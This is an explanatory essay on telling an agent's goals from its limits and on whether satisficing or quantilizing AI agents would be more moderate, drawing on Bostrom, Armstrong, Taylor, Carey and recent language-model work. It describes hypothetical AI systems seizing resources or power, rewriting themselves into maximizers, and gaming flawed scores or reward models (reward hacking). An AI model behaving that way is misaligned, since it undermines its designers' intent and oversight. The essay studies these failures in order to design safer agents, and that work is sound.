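Researchers have begun to look for such evidence inside language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to recover the model's plans and its picture of its surroundings. If an agent walks away from the exit, but its internal map places the exit in the direction it is walking, it is probably mistaken about where the exit is.

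Varied tasks help separate goals from limits if the observer knows what stays the same between them. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people whose quick and deliberate judgements both influence every choice. The deliberate ranking cannot be isolated from choices between two options, but it can be inferred from how adding a third changes the odds between the first two, given the model's account of how the two kinds of judgement combine. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well a language model does the parts of a task. If the language model does worse on the whole task than those abilities allow, inability to do the parts is not the reason. It may still be bad at combining them, so the test does not show that it had a different goal.

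The most direct remedy is to observe agents whose goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, without telling it how the reward led to the behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but in the demonstrations the arm only gestured towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method also coped with demonstrators that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each wrong place corresponded to one right place. Even the goals of an agent that always avoided them would be no harder to infer than those of an agent that always pursued them. But someone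 must know the goals in the training examples, and new agents must err in the same way as the agents in those examples.

One can also ask the agent about its goals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained two language models to choose according to random weights, such as how much price matters compared with size. The weights the models then reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) raised such correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in another by training the models to report accurately. However, the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they decide. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes reports that are wrong because the model did not learn the intended weights from reports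 that misstate the weights it did learn.

A smoker's statement that she wants to quit is good evidence that her smoking is a failure and not her goal, because people assume that speakers are mostly sincere and know something about themselves. That is an assumption about the planner. Speech is also behaviour, so it is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the policy, and a perfect avoider would reliably misstate its goals as well as miss them.

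### A hidden line or no line

Limited agents can still have goals of their own, distinct from their limits, even when an observer can't tell the two apart from behaviour. The two versions of Alice make the same call, but one program aims to win and the other to lose. Anna and Beth differ in what each would drink after long thought, even if they never get the time to think.

Other agents may have no line between their goals and their limits. For example, a vending machine for one customer might store a single score for each drink, −0.61 for tea and −0.22 for coffee, and choose by the formula with an even default. It has no separate records of habit and taste, and it cannot spend longer on a choice. One engineer could describe it as a tea-lover with a coffee habit, and another as a coffee-lover with no habit. Both descriptions would predict its choices equally well, and inspecting the machine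 would not show that either was wrong.

People probably fall somewhere between Alice and the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. The subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Perhaps there is a fact about which answers were mistakes, but it is hard to see. A person who reconsiders such a choice may also be partly deciding what will count as a mistake for her.

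An agent's goal can therefore be specified separately from its limits if its program contains an explicit utility function over outcomes, since anyone who can read the program can state the goal and leave out the rest. If an observer knows an agent only by its behaviour, they need a theory of its limits to find out what its goal is, even if they can then state the goal without mentioning those limits. The goal can't be specified separately for the vending machine, because nothing in the machine determines which part of a score is the goal.

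## Whether a satisficing AI would be more moderate

A programmer can state an agent's goal exactly and still choose a bad one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety research group MIRI, gives the example of an AI system whose only task is to win money on the stock market. The system has no reason to avoid causing a crash, and if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, it will cause one whenever that is the most profitable action. Making it more intelligent will not help if the orthogonality thesis is true, since the thesis holds that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence.

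Satisficing might help because the goals designers write down usually match what they want in ordinary situations and go wrong in extreme ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling past the same bonus forever instead of finishing the race. A program that needed only a respectable score might have finished. A trading system that needed only a 5% return could probably get it by ordinary investing. It might also have less reason to seize power, since people are more likely to grant modest demands and less likely to resist them.

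### A target of ten paperclips

Bostrom doubted that a small target would limit what an agent does. He imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still count them again, test them and replace any that fail, to become more certain that it has succeeded. Each round adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will go on testing, and acquiring resources to test with, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips.

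The argument depends on testing not reducing the agent's utility. Suppose success has a utility of 1, the agent starts with a 1% doubt about its clips, and each round of tests halves the doubt. The first round then adds 0.005 to expected utility, the sixth about 0.00016 and the seventh about 0.00008. The agent stops after six rounds if each one also uses up 0.0001 of utility, but never stops if testing uses up none.

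A designer could therefore penalize the agent for using resources. But the penalty would have to cover everything the agent might damage, and a designer who could list all of that would probably not have chosen a bad goal. The reading group's notes also suggest giving the agent a short time horizon. An agent that cares only whether ten clips are on a desk at noon has no reason to run tests at one o'clock, though it could still do a lot of damage before noon.

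### Outcome, probability and expected utility

Bostrom's agent has a limited goal but still maximizes expected utility. A satisficer may follow a different decision rule, and its behaviour depends on what has to be good enough. Suppose an agent must make at least ten paperclips and has thought of four plans.

| Plan | Chance of at least ten clips | Expected number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Run a small machine that makes ten clips, but fails completely one time in twenty | 95% | 9.5 |
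| Run the machine, then build a laboratory to test and replace the clips | 99.999% | about 10 |
| Seize a steelworks, which yields a million clips if it succeeds | 99% | 990,000 |
| Take a gamble with one chance in a million of a billion clips | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

An agent can satisfice on the outcome by giving every result with at least ten clips a utility of 1 and every other result 0. If it then maximizes expected utility, it must choose the laboratory, because that plan has the highest chance of success, which is Bostrom's problem again. Simon's two-step rule from 1955 is stricter, because under it the agent accepts only actions whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. None of the four plans qualifies, so the agent must keep searching or lower its standard.

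An agent that satisfices on probability accepts any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. It can run the small machine and stop, but it can also build the laboratory or seize the steelworks. If an agent instead satisfices on expected utility, measured in clips, with a target of nine, it can choose any of the four plans, including a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. Simon listed both rules in his 1953 draft.

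The last two rules allow a modest plan but do not favour it. Simon's agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, so how moderate it is depends on the order in which it thinks of plans. A person would think of the small machine long before the steelworks, but a very capable planner might not.

Another approach is to make each further gain worth less than the last. Suppose ten clips are worth 10 units and a million are worth only 20. A 1% chance of a million clips is then worth 0.2 units, so the agent much prefers ten clips for certain. Researchers at Forethought propose making AIs averse to risk in roughly this way. A misaligned AI might then accept payment for revealing evidence of its misalignment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail. This proposal changes the AI's utility function but leaves it a maximizer, so it discourages risky plans but not extreme plans that are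 unlikely to fail.

### Becoming a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent that satisfices on expected utility might not remain a satisficer. At every decision a maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Unless other agents punish maximizers, it follows that

E[U if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists]

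A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. This may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy as a satisficer. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers rule out every variant of this move.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer would meet any target the agent could meet by remaining a satisficer. But an agent that already expects to meet its target has no reason to want more, so it may just as well remain a satisficer.

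A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer does have to change. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight clips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

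Sally could have met a target of 8.5 without rewriting herself. Other readers noted that she would also not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, though she would then behave exactly like a maximizer. A satisficer is therefore most likely to act like a maximizer when its target is hard to reach. Even with an easy target, its rule gives it no reason not to become a maximizer, build one, or seize a steelworks.

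### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent whose rule does count against unusual plans. Her quantilizer, published in 2016, starts from a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its probability under D. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the person might take.

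Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.1. The quantilizer picks one of the best 100, so each of them has a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/1,000. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

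Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one of the 1,000 actions does one unit of harm and the rest do none, the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01, while a maximizer's could be 1, because the harmful action might have the highest expected utility. The designer does not need to know which action is harmful, or why. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee.

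The same bound gives a partial answer to Armstrong. If people build maximizers in one case out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will build one in at most one case out of 100,000. But if the base distribution came from records of AI researchers at work, building a maximizer might not be unusual.

A quantilizer is closely related to Simon's satisficer. Suppose an agent draws plans one at a time from the base distribution and takes the first that meets its standard. If a tenth of the plans meet it, the agent chooses exactly as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does, and the same bound applies. If only one plan in a million meets it, the bound allows a million times the base harm and is nearly useless. So a satisficer can be moderate if it considers ordinary plans first and ordinary plans often meet its standard. The designer learns which plans are ordinary from records of people's behaviour,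 because the rule of stopping at good enough does not identify them.

### Where the guarantee fails

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. Ten times a small risk may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a broken machine, but not when it is a catastrophe. According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

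Repetition is a problem because the factor of 1/q can apply again at every step. Suppose a disaster requires five particular moves in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base distribution. Sampling from that distribution would produce all five once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks each move separately with q = 0.1 could make each one 10% of the time, and all five once in 100,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often. A designer can restore the original bound by having the agent choose among whole plans, but this requires a base distribution over whole plans.

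Carey identified another condition, which is that the designer's written score must not leave out large hidden benefits. Suppose one action in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of a million units and another has a hidden harm of a million. These cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless on average. If the written score puts the harmful action in the top tenth and the beneficial one below it, a quantilizer loses 10,000 units on average. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

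Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Each quantilizer learned to copy the human demonstrations that did best on the flawed score.

| Task | Flawed score | What the maximizer did | Recorded demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish | 901 |
| Make a robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
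| Play pinball without using a known trick | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Quantilizers did better than the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks. But they did clearly better than a program that copied all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1%. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that program, although pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the protection in these experiments therefore seems to have come from imitating people.

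### Planning for a range instead of a maximum

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that doesn't maximize anything. The user chooses some quantities to measure and specifies a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set. In their example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, so buying an eleventh piece would be a failure.

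The agent must bring the expected totals into this set. It first works out a range of totals it can still achieve from each situation. At each step it picks an action freely and checks which totals would remain achievable. If the action would take it too far in one direction, it sometimes takes another action that compensates.

Suppose the agent should make 10 paperclips on average. The action it prefers leads to at most 8 clips, while another leads to at least 14. It takes the first with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓, because ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10. In the next step, it aims for 8 clips if it took the first action and 14 if it took the second.

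Many policies can meet the same aspiration, so the designer can have the agent choose among them for safety. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble what people usually do. It could also avoid situations that would let it make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could also have unintended consequences. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

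This agent has no reason to turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. But its guarantee applies only to the average. Unless it also tries to reduce the variation, the agent in the example ends up with eight clips or 14, never ten. A user can instead set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 0.1% chance of a particular accident, but must then think of the accident in advance. When there is only one quantity to measure, the method also calculates the policies that would make it as large and as small as possible, so the agent has to work out how to make the most paperclips it can, even though it never aims to make that many.

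The published algorithm requires a complete model of the environment and an aspiration the agent can achieve. Dima and colleagues reported preliminary experiments in which an agent with a single quantity learned what it needed from experience. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines what happens to a learner when its target is out of reach. For each action, the learner multiplies the share of past trials in which it chose that action by how far the action exceeds or falls short of the target.

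Suppose two slot machines pay out 60% and 40% of the time. With a target of 50%, the learner settles on the first machine, because playing it more often raises its product. With a target of 70%, the machines fall short by 10 and 30 percentage points. Playing the better one more often now lowers its product, so the learner keeps returning to the worse one, playing it about a quarter of the time. An agent with an unreachable target therefore never stops exploring. Simon proposed lowering the target, which would let the agent settle. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how agents with several goals adjust their targets one at a time, and *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) takes up this theory for artificial decision-makers.

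### Thresholds for language models

A common way to improve a language model's output is to generate several answers and pick the one that a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, scores highest. The more answers there are, the more likely one of them exploits a flaw in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the "hacking threshold", the point at which further selection starts to lower the true quality of the chosen answer.

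Suppose a reward model gives answers scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each answer's true value equals its score, except that answers scoring above 99 are worthless and score that high only because of errors in the model.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Take any answer | 49 |
| Take the best-scoring of 10 | 81 |
| Take the best-scoring of 100 | 36 |
| Take the first that scores above 90 | 85 |
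| Take the first that scores above 99 | 0 |

A satisficer does best here if its standard is high but below the point where the scores become unreliable. Someone who does not know where that point is can set the standard so high that the satisficer does worse than if it accepted any answer.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers instead. The researchers trained this penalty on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on harder mathematics and a broad set of reasoning tasks. The penalty works only if it is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. As with quantilizers, the protection comes from staying close to what is typical, but the program still picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

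*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea more directly. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one quality, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level. To choose the level for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of a set of prompts. A reward model scored the answers' harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 labeled each answer as harmless or not. Over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 were labeled harmless, so the researchers set the threshold there.

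SITAlign adjusts a model's output as the model writes, without retraining it. For each possible next token, it estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be. It then raises the model's original probabilities for tokens with good estimates. Harmlessness gets extra weight only when the answer would otherwise fall short of the threshold. MOD, the method it was compared with, maximizes a weighted sum of both qualities.

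The researchers compared the methods on three pairs of qualities, using models with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, which gave the method a win-or-tie rate. With harmlessness as the constraint, SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. With humour as the constraint, the improvement was about 10%. MOD scored higher on the constrained qualities. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers less helpful, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

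These results show that a model can become more helpful if it does not have to be as harmless as possible. They are weaker evidence that its answers are safe enough. The researchers set the thresholds so that the answers would match or beat the baseline's half the time, which is a modest standard for harmlessness. The formula also constrains the average score, so a very harmless continuation can make up for a harmful one.

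SITAlign also differs from the satisficers that Armstrong and Bostrom discussed because it maximizes its main goal, helpfulness, with no upper limit, though with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Its developers left open whether thresholds can stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. Their models only answered prompts, so the models had no opportunity to acquire resources or build a maximizer.

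Experiments on how consistently models pursue goals also provide little evidence of moderation. Abels and colleagues told language models to care only about the environment. In one game the models pursued almost nothing else, but in another they gave the environment much less weight. Nothing in the results suggests that they did so because they had already achieved enough.
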